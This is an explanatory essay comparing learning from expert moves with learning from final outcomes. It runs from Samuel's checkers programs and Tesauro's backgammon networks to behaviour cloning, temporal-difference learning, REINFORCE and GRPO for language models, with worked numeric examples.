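# Learning from expert moves and learning from outcomes

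## Expert choices and final results as training information

A computer program that has to make a long series of choices can learn from two kinds of information. Its designers can show it what an expert chose in each situation and adjust it until it tends to choose the same. They can also let it act, then adjust it so that the choices that preceded a good result become more likely. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, tried both on the checkers programs he wrote from the 1950s on, and developers of language models use both today. An expert's choices and a final result give different information about the same game, so a program trained on only one can miss what it could have learned from the other.

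### Positions, choices and results

In checkers, two players take turns choosing a legal move. Researchers call the situation a player faces at each turn a position, or a state. After a few dozen rounds, one player has won or the game is a draw.

A language model that writes out the solution to a mathematics problem goes through the same kind of chain, but without an opponent. Its position is the problem plus everything it has written so far. Its choice is the next token (a word or a piece of a word), usually from tens of thousands of options, whereas a checkers player has perhaps eight moves. Appending the token gives the next position. The model may make several thousand such choices before it reaches a final answer. Some training methods divide the chain more coarsely and treat each line of working as a single choice.

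A program can choose between moves using an evaluation function, which gives each position a number. Samuel's programs computed this number from features of the board, such as how many more pieces one side had than the other, how freely the pieces could move and who controlled the centre. In the simplest version, the program multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the products. It could then score the board after each legal move and take the move with the highest score. In practice, it looked several moves ahead, assumed the opponent would choose the replies worst for the program, and scored the final boards in those sequences. In this design, learning mostly means changing the weights.

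A policy assigns a probability to each available choice in a position, without using scores. Language models work this way, computing a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Adding the rule "take the best-scoring move" turns an evaluation function into a policy, but a policy cannot be turned into an evaluation function in the same way. If a policy puts nine-tenths of its probability on one move, that move is presumably the best available, but the player may still be winning easily or hopelessly lost.

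An expert move is the choice an expert made in a given position. The early literature calls it a book move because checkers and chess players publish their games in books, but one can also watch an expert at work or ask what he would do. A slow program that searches very deeply can also act as the expert for a fast one that lacks the time to do so. For a language model, each token in a worked solution written by a person is an expert move.

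An outcome reward is a number that scores the final result of a whole sequence of choices. It might be one for a win and zero for a loss, or one if the model's last line matches the known answer and zero if it doesn't. Because the reward arrives only at the end, it creates the problem of credit assignment, which is to work out which choices deserve credit or blame for the result. Suppose a model drops a minus sign in the fourth line of a solution, then reasons correctly for twenty more lines and reaches a wrong answer. The reward is zero, which doesn't indicate which line was wrong. If the model later makes a second mistake that cancels the first, the reward is one, and both mistakes get some of the credit.

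### Samuel's checkers programs

Learning from play came first. In 1959 Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that improved by playing against a copy of itself. The learning copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights during play, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed throughout each game. At each turn Alpha compared the score it had saved for the board at its previous move with the score its look-ahead now produced. If the newer score was higher, the older one had probably been too low, and Alpha shifted its weights to close the gap. Later researchers developed this idea of correcting an earlier estimate with a later one into temporal-difference learning.

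The program used the actual result of the game much more crudely, to judge a whole set of weights at once. When a game ended, a neutral part of the program decided which copy had won or stood better. If it was Alpha, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If it was Beta, Alpha got a black mark. After a set number of marks, usually three, the program assumed that Alpha was on the wrong track and set its most important weight to zero to get it off that track. The move-by-move learning used the program's own later scores rather than wins and losses.

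Samuel saw that a program that corrects its scores by its own scores could make them agree perfectly by scoring something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the checkerboard. He prevented this by keeping one feature, the advantage in pieces, outside the learning procedure, with a fixed weight and a fixed sign. The sign effectively determined which game the program learned to play. Samuel pointed out that with the sign reversed, the program would get better and better at give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

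Samuel soon ran into trouble with credit assignment. The early version of his program ignored small changes in score, so it credited boards from which a spectacular move was possible instead of the earlier boards where quieter moves had prepared for it. Samuel then had the program wait until the change in score was large enough to count before correcting its estimate of the board where that change began. He admitted that this risked the opposite error, crediting a board too far back, and wrote that nobody had yet devised a precise way to assign credit correctly.

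The 1959 program could also play through games from checkers books, but Samuel did not let it learn from them. In each position, it picked its own move, counted the legal moves it rated above and below the master's, and then made the master's move and continued. He used the resulting measure of agreement as a test and to choose among several scoring formulas he had set by hand for a separate experiment. Otherwise he avoided giving the program human knowledge of good play, because he wanted to see what the learning techniques could do.

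By 1967 Samuel had changed his mind about the books. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported a program that took the masters' moves as its training information, using about 250,000 board positions from master play. The program went through the games first from one side and then from the other. At each position it found the move it preferred, compared it with the book move, and adjusted its evaluation, setting each feature's weight by how often that feature favoured the book move over the alternatives. It then made the book move, whatever it had preferred, and went on to the next position.

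The program processed 300 to 600 book moves a minute, compared with roughly one move a minute in actual games. Samuel attributed the difference partly to the small amount of look-ahead that each book move required. When learning from play, the program had needed careful scores, worked back from many moves ahead, before it could assign credit, but the book move let it assign credit directly. The book games also provided better positions because they followed master play from the first move, while a beginner that learns by playing spends its early games on positions that only beginners reach.

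Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*, a survey of how programmers adjust game-playing programs, traces both learning from play and learning from expert moves back to Samuel. It follows learning from play to the backgammon program TD-Gammon and several chess programs, and learning from expert moves to the chess machine Deep Thought, whose builders tuned its evaluation with an extended form of Samuel's method.

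### Along the line of play and across the alternatives

Samuel used the two kinds of information in different programs but did not emphasize the difference between them. Paul Utgoff and Jeffery Clouse, at the University of Massachusetts, did so in 1991, when they identified two fundamentally different sources of training information for an evaluation function. One is the future payoff, which is what a player eventually gets from a series of decisions starting at some position. The other is the decision an expert makes in a given position.

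They illustrate the difference with a tree. The current board is at the top, and a branch leads down from it for each legal move. Three moves, for example, lead to three new boards, B, C and D, each with its own branches down to the end of the game. If an expert chooses the move to C, one can infer that C is better than both B and D. This information runs sideways in the tree, between boards with the same parent. It doesn't show how good C is, since all three boards may be lost and C may only delay the loss longest. That doesn't matter for choosing a move, because a player only has to know which option is best, and any evaluation function that puts the boards in the right order will do.

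Suppose instead that there is no expert, and the program itself moves to C, plays on and wins. The win is evidence that every board along the way was good, from the last one before the end back up to C and the board at the top. This information runs vertically, along the line the game took. B and D are off that line, so their scores stay the same unless the change in weights happens to move them too. D might have won in half the time, but the program would have to play another game through D to find out.

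Expert choices and final results can both shape the same evaluation function, because both are used to correct the same set of weights. Utgoff and Clouse concluded that it was a mistake to argue about which kind of information is superior when a program could learn from both. The two can conflict, however. An expert may prefer a move even though the program loses every time it plays it. The losses alone do not show whether the expert is wrong about the move or the program plays the later moves too badly to benefit from it.

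A printed master game contains both kinds of information, the moves and the result, and a programmer can use either. The methods that Chessprogramming Wiki groups under "value adaptation" train the evaluation function to predict how the masters' games ended, without considering which moves the masters preferred. Samuel's book learning relied mainly on the moves, but it also used results to decide whose moves counted as expert. Most of his book games were draws, and where one side had won, he used only the winner's moves.

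### How much is in the signal, and what is missing from it

A win or a loss gives a program little to learn from. Alan Turing (1950) argued, when there were almost no learning programs, that if a teacher can communicate with a pupil only by reward and punishment, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of a poem by a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. Turing wanted additional, "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give the machine orders in some language. Expert moves are a different kind of extra channel, and a fairly dense one, because a game has only one result but an expert decision at every turn. How much faster a program learns from expert moves than from results, and whether what it learns is as useful, are empirical questions whose answers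 vary by task.

Either signal can also reward the wrong thing. Samuel found that bad play by the opponent frequently misled his 1959 program, because it attributed the resulting improvement in its position to its own evaluation. He partly fixed this by having the program learn less when a position turned out better than expected than when it turned out worse. The simplest way to train on expert moves assumes that the expert's move was the only correct one. Samuel knew that this was often false, since a position may offer several good moves and the books contain outright errors. He expected such errors to cancel out if the books were usually right, there were many moves, and each adjustment was a suitable size.

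A record of expert moves leaves out the reasons for them, and adding more games does not easily correct this. Samuel consulted some of the best checkers players in the world when he listed his features, and found them "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". They seemed to use some concepts that he could not define well enough to program. Masters who looked at the 1967 program thought its main defect was that it never stuck to a strategy and treated every board as a new problem. An anonymous reviewer of the paper added that a good player will sometimes choose a distant objective and manoeuvre toward it for many moves while the opponent suspects nothing. Samuel's library of book games might contain each of those moves, but it would not record the objective.

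Samuel returned to the subject in an unpublished draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980). People, he wrote, learn from their own experience, by watching experts, and by hearing experts say what they were thinking. His programs had learned in the first two ways, but they had never been "privy to the thought processes" behind the moves they trained on, which he now considered a grievous omission. The program had to credit or debit all its features more or less indiscriminately for each book move, and only the average over a great many moves pushed the weights in a sensible direction. Samuel called the resulting improvement a triumph of brute speed. A larger library would have improved the averages without adding any feature missing from his list. In 1967 he had already identified the completeness of that list as the basic limit on what the program could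 learn from books.

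## How an expert's move becomes a training signal

The record of an expert's move contains a position and the move chosen, but no score for a program to reproduce. To learn from it, the program also needs the moves the expert could have made but didn't, which in a board game it can generate from the rules. It lists the legal moves and adjusts its weights so that, among the resulting positions, the one reached by the expert's move scores highest. Methods used since the 1960s differ mostly in how they adjust the weights.

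Samuel's 1967 checkers program arranged the features of each legal move in a table. With nine legal moves and 27 features, the table had nine rows and 27 columns, and the program treated the row for the book's move as the best. When a capture was pending, the program played out the exchange and took the features from the resulting board, so it compared positions after a short search.

### A choice as a set of inequalities

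A made-up game with two features and three legal moves can illustrate the mechanism. The features are material (the advantage in pieces) and mobility (freedom to move), and the program's current weights are 1.0 for material and 0.1 for mobility.

| Move | Material | Mobility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The program prefers B, which wins a piece. The expert played A.

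Write w for the list of weights, f(A) for the feature values of the position that A leads to, and w·f(A) for the score, which is each weight times its feature, added up. If the expert was right to prefer A to B, then correct weights must satisfy w·f(A) > w·f(B). Utgoff and Clouse, in *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning*, move everything to one side and get the general form:

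w·(f(chosen) − f(rejected)) > 0

The program can read both sets of features off the board, so only the weights are unknown. Each rejected move gives one inequality of this kind, so a position with nine legal moves gives eight.

In the example, f(A) − f(B) is (−1, 4), so the weight on mobility must be more than a quarter of the weight on material. The difference f(A) − f(C) is (0, 3), which requires only that the weight on mobility be positive. The current weights satisfy the second inequality, with a value of 0.3, but violate the first, with a value of −0.6. The expert's single move therefore shows that four units of mobility are worth more than a piece, provided that these two features cover whatever the expert had in mind.

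If a set of weights satisfies all the inequalities, doubling those weights also satisfies them, and usually many other sets do too. Since only the order of the positions matters, Utgoff and Clouse expected finding any of these solutions to be easier than finding the function that gives each position its exact value. There may also be no solution, either because the expert was inconsistent or because the features are too poor to express the order the expert's choices imply.

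To correct a violated inequality, call the difference between the two sets of features d and add some multiple c of d to the weights. Adding anything at right angles to d would leave the comparison as it was, so this is the shortest route to the desired change. Utgoff and Clouse choose c so that the corrected comparison comes out at exactly 1:

(w + c·d)·d = 1, which gives c = (1 − w·d) / (d·d)

Their test problem was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a position's value measures how far it is from the solution. Lower is therefore better, and their version uses −1 in place of 1. The size of the target hardly matters because, as they note, any value on the correct side of zero would satisfy the inequality.

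For A against B, w·d is −0.6 and d·d is 1 + 16 = 17, so c is 1.6/17, or about 0.094. The new weights are about (0.91, 0.48). A now scores 1.91 and B 0.91, which puts A ahead by the required 1. The rule makes no correction for C, because A already scored above it. Once the expert's move scores above every alternative, the weights stay the same until they fail to rank the expert's move first in another position.

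### Samuel's count

Samuel had found his weights without solving anything. For each feature separately, his program went through the book positions and counted the rejected moves on which the feature had a lower value than on the book move. Call that total L. It also counted the rejected moves on which the feature had a higher value, H. The weight was then

(L − H) / (L + H)

A feature that is always higher on the master's move than on the alternatives gets a weight of +1, one that is always lower gets −1, and one that is higher as often as it is lower gets 0. Samuel had used the same formula in 1959 to measure how well the whole program agreed with the masters. He now applied it to each feature separately and used the result as that feature's weight.

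He computed separate weights for six phases of the game, defined by the number of pieces left on the board. In a run over roughly 150,000 positions, the feature GUARD, which recorded control of the back row, received a weight of 0.36 in the second phase, 0.62 in the fourth and 0.81 in the fifth. The program had learned from the books, without being told, that holding the back row matters more as the board empties.

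Utgoff and Clouse recognised this procedure as an early case of learning from preferences between positions. When Samuel computed the weights, he left out ties, the rejected moves on which a feature had the same value as on the book move, so the divisor L + H varied from feature to feature. This differs slightly from Utgoff and Clouse's description, in which the divisor is the same for every feature and only sets the scale. Suppose one feature differs from its value on the book move on only 10 of 100 rejected moves, and favours the book move on 9 of those 10. Its weight is 0.8. Another feature differs on all 100 and favours the book move on 70, so its weight is 0.4. With a common divisor, the second feature would have had five times the weight of the first. Samuel reported that most of his highly weighted features were zero on most moves but very informative when they were not.

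The count takes little computation, but it discards useful information. In the three-move example, mobility is higher on A than on either alternative, so L is 2, H is 0 and the weight is +1. Material is higher on B and tied on C, so its weight is −1. Weights set from this position alone would reward losing pieces, and only averaging over many positions corrects this. The count also ignores how far a feature differs, so mobility of 4 against 1 counts the same as 4 against 3. Because it treats each feature separately, two features that measure nearly the same thing both receive full weight, and the program counts the property twice. Samuel was aware of a related danger, that many weak features could together outweigh one good one. He mentioned that raising the weights to a power greater than 1 might help.

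Utgoff and Clouse's correction rule avoids the double counting because it changes all the weights together and stops when their combined score ranks the moves correctly.

Samuel also adapted his count to combinations of features. He put related features into small groups and gave each group a table with an entry for every combination of values, such as "ahead in the centre, level on the back row". If a position had n rejected moves, the program added n to a running total A for the combination that the book move produced, and added 1 to a total D for the combination produced by each rejected move. The value of an entry was (A − D)/(A + D). Adding n for the book move kept the grand totals of A and D equal. It also made being rejected once count for less than being chosen, since another authority might have recommended one of the rejected moves. With these tables the program could learn that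 one feature is valuable only in combination with another, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

### Tesauro's comparison network

A more obvious approach is to ask the expert to score the moves and train the program to reproduce the scores. Gerald Tesauro, himself a strong player, tried this first for backgammon. For the program that he and Sejnowski describe in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, he went through 3,202 positions and scored moves from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best. A position with a given roll of the dice often allows about twenty moves, too many for him to score them all, so he left most of them unscored.

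The unscored moves were a problem because a network trained only on the moves an expert thought worth discussing never learns what a bad move looks like. During training, Tesauro and Sejnowski skipped an unscored move most of the time and otherwise gave it a random target between −65 and +35. The range leaned negative because they assumed that a move the expert had passed over was more likely to be bad than good. With this crude method, their best network won about 59% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, compared with 45% without the random targets.

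By 1988 Tesauro had given up scoring, for reasons he set out in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*. Scoring every alternative takes an expert an enormous amount of time, much of it spent on moves not worth considering. More importantly, experts in many fields do not think in absolute scores, but they constantly choose one option over others. The natural way to collect training data is therefore to record an expert at work, noting the options he had and the one he chose. This also solves the problem of unscored moves, since every move the expert passed over becomes an example of a move worse than his choice.

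Tesauro's new network took two final positions, a and b, as its input. Training pushed its single output toward 1 if a was better and toward 0 if b was better. To choose a move, a program compares each legal move with the best one so far, so twenty moves take about twenty comparisons instead of the four hundred needed to try every pairing.

An ordinary network of this kind can produce inconsistent rankings. It might rank a above b when a is on the left, but b above a when they change places. It might also rank a above b, b above c and c above a, which leaves no best move. Tesauro prevented both problems by splitting the network into two halves that connect only at the output. One half receives only a and the other only b. The halves have identical weights, so each uses the same calculation to reduce its position to a single number, v(a) or v(b). Their connections to the output have equal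 strength and opposite sign, so the output depends only on v(a) − v(b). Swapping the positions reverses the sign of this difference and therefore the ranking. Cycles are impossible because if v(a) is greater than v(b) and v(b) is greater than v(c), then v(a) is greater than v(c). Since the halves are identical, the computer has to store only one.

After training, either half can serve on its own as an evaluation function. Tesauro thought this valuable because a backgammon player has to judge positions as well as rank moves, especially when deciding whether to offer to double the stakes. However, training only determines the order of positions that compete with each other, since adding 10 to every v would leave all the comparisons unchanged. It doesn't determine the value of v at which a player becomes more likely to win than lose, which the player needs to know to make that decision.

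For training data, Tesauro played both sides of 400 games and recorded his preferred move in each position, without comments. He set aside positions where the two sides had passed each other and were racing home, sorted the rest into five categories, and trained a separate network for each. He then tested the networks on 200 unseen positions per category and measured the agreement rate, the share of positions in which a network picked his move. In the largest and hardest category, which covered all positions outside four special types, agreement rose from 58% with the older scoring method to 65% with comparison training. The new network had about 300 weights, compared with about 8,000 in the old one. Agreement rose by about six points in two of the smaller categories, barely changed in another, and fell from 56% to 54% in the fourth.

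The gains carried over into play. Tesauro combined the specialist networks into one program, which won 64% of 2,000 games against Gammontool, compared with 59% of 500 games for the scoring networks. The share of games won against Tesauro himself rose from an estimated 35% to about 42%. The change in the program's worst moves struck him most. The old networks had made a terrible blunder about every other game, often for no reason anyone could find. The new ones blundered less often and less badly, and a person could understand their mistakes.

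These figures favour comparison, though less firmly than they first appear to. With only 200 test positions, an agreement rate can easily be three or four points off by chance, so the rise from 58% to 65% is not decisive on its own. The rise against Gammontool is about twice its standard error. Tesauro also changed several things at once. The old networks needed an elaborate description of how a move altered the board, using backgammon concepts such as "slotting" and "stripping", while the new ones received only the final positions. He also removed the random targets, which he thought might account for some of the improvement in blunders. But the simpler input was itself a benefit of comparison, because every alternative starts from the same board, and a network that compares the resulting positions doesn't need a description of how each move changed it.

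Comparison training took more computing time than the scoring method. The program presented each alternative to the network on both the left and the right, about forty comparisons per position in all, whereas with the scoring method it had presented three or four moves. Tesauro had to write special code to make the training fast enough.

The networks that produced these results had no hidden units, the intermediate layer that allows a network to compute more than a weighted sum. Tesauro tried adding them and was surprised to find no improvement, which he could not explain. Without hidden units, v(a) is w·f(a), so the output depends on w·(f(a) − f(b)), the same quantity as in Utgoff and Clouse's inequality. This makes the contrast that Utgoff and Clouse drew between the two methods a minor one for these networks. They pointed out that Tesauro's network takes both positions as input while their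 method needs only the difference, but the mirrored halves of his network compute that difference anyway.

### From pairs to probabilities

Behaviour cloning, the modern form of learning from expert moves, trains a policy to give the expert's choice a high probability. The program first turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

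π(A) = e^(w·f(A)) / [e^(w·f(A)) + e^(w·f(B)) + e^(w·f(C))]

The results are all positive and add up to 1, and a higher score means a higher probability. In the example, A has a probability of 0.28, B of 0.51 and C of 0.21.

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for a single recorded choice is −log π(expert's move). The loss is zero if the policy gave the expert's move a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With only two moves, a and b, the softmax probability of a depends only on w·(f(a) − f(b)), and the method becomes Tesauro's pairwise comparison. Cross-entropy extends this comparison to all the available moves at once.

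To find out which way to change the weights, write out the logarithm of the expert's probability. It has two parts:

log π(expert) = w·f(expert) − log[sum over all moves b of e^(w·f(b))]

As the weights change, the first part changes at the rate f(expert). The second part changes at the rate of an average of the features of all the moves, each counted in proportion to its probability. This average is the policy's expected features, the features one would see on average if the policy picked the moves. The direction that raises the expert's probability fastest is therefore

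f(expert) − [sum over all moves b of π(b)·f(b)]

or the expert's features minus the policy's expected features. The gradient of the loss is the same thing with the sign reversed, and a program that wants to lower the loss steps against it. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the discrepancy between a learner's behaviour and the expert's demonstrations as a strong learning signal. In this formula the discrepancy is literally a subtraction.

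In the example, the expert's features are (0, 4). The policy's expected material is 0.51, because only B wins a piece, and its expected mobility is 4 × 0.28 + 1 × 0.21, or about 1.33. Subtracting these from the expert's features gives (−0.51, 2.67). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by a tenth of that, from (1.0, 0.1) to about (0.95, 0.37).

| Move | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
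|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (expert) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

One step was enough to give A the highest probability. Most of the change came from mobility, where A differs most from the alternatives. C has a little mobility, so its score also rose, but its probability fell because A's score rose much more.

The softmax step, like the inequalities, uses the differences f(expert) − f(rejected). Because the probabilities add up to 1, the expert's features minus the expected features equal the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the probability the policy gives that rejected move. In the example this is 0.51 × (−1, 4) plus 0.21 × (0, 3), which again comes to (−0.51, 2.67). The more probability the policy gives a rejected move, the more that move's difference affects the weights, and a move with probability near zero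 has almost no effect.

The correction rule would have ignored C, and it would stop changing the weights once A was ahead. Training with cross-entropy keeps changing them, because the expert's move never reaches a probability of exactly 1. A second step on the same position would take the weights to about (0.92, 0.54), and further steps would keep reducing the weight of material by smaller and smaller amounts. In practice, positions in which the expert did take the piece raise it again. Over a whole collection of games, these changes balance out when the policy's expected features, averaged over all the positions, equal the average features of the expert's choices. The policy then keeps as much material and mobility as the expert does on average, though it may choose differently in a given position.

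The number of disagreements with the expert is hard to minimise directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves every preferred move the same, so the count doesn't show which direction is better. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that replacing this count with the logarithmic loss, or cross-entropy, is a seemingly small change with significant theoretical benefits. It interprets the logarithmic loss as maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the policy under which the recorded behaviour would have been most probable. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves and of things the policy doesn't affect, such as dice rolls. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so minimising the total loss over individual moves also finds the policy that makes the complete games most probable. Standard results then guarantee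 that the learned behaviour approaches the expert's as the data grow, provided that the learner can represent the expert's policy.

The derivation doesn't depend on board games or on a short list of moves. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and applies the same softmax, and a written demonstration supplies the expert's token. The main difference is that the language model learns its features as well as the weights on them. If the features stay fixed, the model is a linear softmax policy like the one in the example. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses linear softmax policies over pretrained features as a simplified model to analyse how language models learn from rewards. When the features change too, the network's score for a token replaces w·f, and the gradient is the slope of the score for the expert's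 token minus the probability-weighted average slope of all the scores.

### Best, and better by an unknown amount

All of these methods assume that the expert's recorded move was better than every other legal move, but they assume nothing about the order of the rejected moves. In the example, the expert's choice of A gives no information about whether B is better than C, and the scores of B and C are a by-product of the features they share with A.

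The methods respond differently when experts disagree. Suppose six of ten experts play A in the example position and four play B. The inequalities now require A to score above B and B to score above A. No weights can satisfy both, so the correction rule moves the weights back and forth for as long as training continues. With cross-entropy, the probabilities settle near 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which corresponds to a difference in score of about 0.41. This difference reflects only how often experts chose each move, not how much better A is. If all ten had played A, training would push its probability toward 1, whether A was the only move that avoided immediate defeat or the experts had merely learned from the same book.

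The sizes in the other methods also come from the programmer. Utgoff and Clouse's rule puts the chosen position ahead by 1 because they picked 1 as the target, and Samuel's count gives a near-equal alternative and a blunder one mark each. The expert's record is the same whether the rejected move was slightly worse or would have lost at once.

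## How a final result becomes a training signal

When a game ends, the program has one number and a long list of positions and choices that led to it. It has to use that number to learn about the whole list. It can train its evaluation function to predict the result from every position in the game. It can adjust its estimate for each position toward its estimate for the next, so that the result gradually affects the estimates for earlier positions. Or it can skip estimating positions and make the choices in successful attempts more probable, which is how developers now train language models on results.

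### Fitting every position to the result

The most direct method treats a finished game as a set of examples, one per position, all with the same answer. After a loss, every position the program passed through counts as one that leads to a loss. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the correction for position t as

change in weights = α · (z − P_t) · (slope of P_t)

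Here z is the result, P_t is the program's prediction of it at position t, and the slope is the rate at which that prediction changes with each weight. The learning rate α is a small number that the programmer chooses. The weights change to raise the prediction if the result was better than predicted, and to lower it if the result was worse.

In the three-move example, the program started with weights of 1.0 for material and 0.1 for mobility, and it gave the highest score to B, which wins a piece. Suppose it plays B and loses. Results are recorded as 0 for a loss and 1 for a win, so the program uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), to convert B's score to a prediction between 0 and 1. B's score of 1.0 becomes a prediction of 0.73, and the error is 0 − 0.73 = −0.73.

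With the cross-entropy loss, the correction to each weight is just α times the error times the feature. At a rate of 0.1, the material weight falls by 0.073, from 1.0 to about 0.93. The mobility weight stays at 0.1, because the position after B has no mobility. (Sutton's rule minimises the squared error instead, which multiplies the step by P(1 − P), about 0.2 here, and would lower the material weight only to 0.986.)

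B now scores 0.93 and A still scores 0.40, so the program still ranks B higher. It has learned nothing about A because it never reached the position after A. If it always takes the best-scoring move and trains only on the position after B, it has to lose nine games in a row before B's score falls below A's and it tries A.

The expert's move put A first in a single step, but the two step sizes are not comparable, because the programmer sets the learning rate for each method separately. The material weight fell slightly further after the loss than after the expert's move. The example shows what information each signal contains, but not how fast a program would learn from it. Unlike the expert's move, the loss also lowers the estimate of the position itself, from 0.73 to 0.72, whereas comparisons between moves don't determine the overall level of the scores.

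### Correcting each estimate by the next

Fitting positions to results ignores the order of the positions. Sutton gives the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he puts the chance at 50%, and on Tuesday, with newer observations, at 75%. He could wait until Saturday to find out whether Monday's forecast was too low, but Tuesday's forecast is already evidence that it was. Temporal-difference learning uses that evidence immediately to raise the forecast for days like Monday.

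Samuel's 1959 checkers program worked this way, and Sutton calls it the earliest and best-known use of such a method. His own contribution was a general rule, TD(λ), and the first proofs about when it works. At each step the rule changes the weights by

α · (P_{t+1} − P_t) · (s_t + λ·s_{t−1} + λ²·s_{t−2} + …)

where s_t is the slope of the prediction at position t. After the last position, the actual result z takes the place of the next prediction. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back each surprise reaches.

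At λ = 0, a change in the prediction corrects only the estimate for the position just before it. At λ = 1, it corrects the estimates for all earlier positions equally, so the changes applied to position t add up to (P_{t+1} − P_t) + (P_{t+2} − P_{t+1}) + … + (z − P_m), where m is the last position. The middle terms cancel, leaving z − P_t. TD(1) therefore makes the same total correction as fitting every position to the result, provided the program updates its weights only after the game. TD(1) spreads the arithmetic over the game, so the program doesn't have to store every position until the end.

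Suppose the program evaluated three positions between B and the loss, with predictions of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.30. Each setting of λ assigns these positions the following errors.

| Position | Prediction | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After B | 0.73 | −0.73 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Later | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Last before the loss | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

With λ = 0, the program lowers its estimate for the position after B only slightly, because it still rated its chances as fair one position later. This is an improvement if the real mistake came afterwards. If B was the mistake and the program's estimates were slow to reflect it, the program needs several more games to lower its estimate for the position after B accordingly.

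Sutton argues that training on a guess can be better than training on the true result, because the result may depend on luck. In his example, a game-playing program reaches a position it has never seen, moves to one from which it has lost 90% of many past games, and then wins by luck. Fitting to the result marks the new position as winning, while TD(0) ignores the lucky win and marks the position as bad because it led to a bad one. Sutton also notes that TD(0) will undervalue the new position if the program always wins when it reaches the bad position through the new one, because TD(0) judges the bad position by its average record.

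He tested the rule on a random walk along five squares in a row, with an exit at each end. Each walk began in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability, and the program estimated the chance of exiting on the right from each square. Across 100 training sets of ten walks each, fitting to the final result (λ = 1) gave the worst estimates. λ = 0 was best when the program went through each set repeatedly until its weights settled. A value near 0.3 was best when it saw each set only once, because TD(0) passes information about the result back only one square per walk.

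The random walk suits temporal-difference learning unusually well because the next square depends only on the current one, and the program's input always identifies the current square. A checkers program that represents the board with a few dozen features may treat different positions as identical. The experiment therefore shows that the method can have an advantage, but not how large that advantage is in an actual game. Tesauro's TD-Gammon later tested the method on a much harder problem, backgammon.

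The final result also guards against the danger Samuel had seen, that a program could make its scores agree by measuring something constant. Sutton's rule moves the last prediction toward the real result, so a constant score keeps producing errors whenever some games end in wins and others in losses.

### Making successful choices more probable

A policy gradient method changes the probabilities of choices directly. The program samples its moves from its own policy, plays to the end, and receives a reward R. It then changes its weights in the direction

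R · (sum over its moves of the slope of log π(move))

This is the REINFORCE rule, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) traces it to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. Behaviour cloning also uses the slope of log π, which there was the features of the expert's move minus the policy's expected features. REINFORCE is therefore behaviour cloning on the program's own moves, with each game weighted by its reward.

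With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the program would learn nothing from losing with B, because the update would be multiplied by zero. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, roughly the expected reward, and multiply by R − b. A loss then lowers the probability of the moves played. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because the features of the sampled move minus the expected features average to zero over the moves the policy might sample, and multiplying by a constant keeps that average at zero. A good baseline also reduces the noise in the updates.

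Suppose the program normally wins half its games, so b is 0.5. B's features are (1, 0) and the policy's expected features are (0.51, 1.33), so the difference is (0.49, −1.33). Multiplying this difference by 0 − 0.5 and by a learning rate of 0.1 gives the change in the weights, which become about (0.98, 0.17). B's probability drops from 0.51 to 0.46 and A's rises from 0.28 to 0.34.

This time the loss did raise A's probability, although it provided no evidence about A. The step increased the weight on mobility, and A has the most mobility, so all the probability taken from B went to A. C has only a little mobility, and its probability fell slightly. A's probability would have risen by the same amount if A led to an immediate defeat.

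### Comparing answers to the same question

Language models now learn from results mostly through policy gradients. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Pipelines* that this was partly because complete demonstrations of long tasks, such as researching and writing a report, are prohibitively expensive to collect. Results are often cheaper to collect. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts and an automatic check determines which ones are rewarded.

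REINFORCE applies directly to language models. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the update is the reward minus a baseline, (R − b), times the slope of that sum. The baseline is the hard part. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an earlier standard method, estimates the expected reward by training a second network, which is typically about as large as the language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced that network with a simple comparison in a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

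The model samples a group of answers to the same question. A check or a reward model scores each one, and the average score serves as the baseline. Answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and every token in the answer gets that same number. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

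If four answers in a group of sixteen are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, which add up to zero across the group. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been 3.87, so dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. Some later variants leave out the division because it can bias training. Without it, the correct answers in this example get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.

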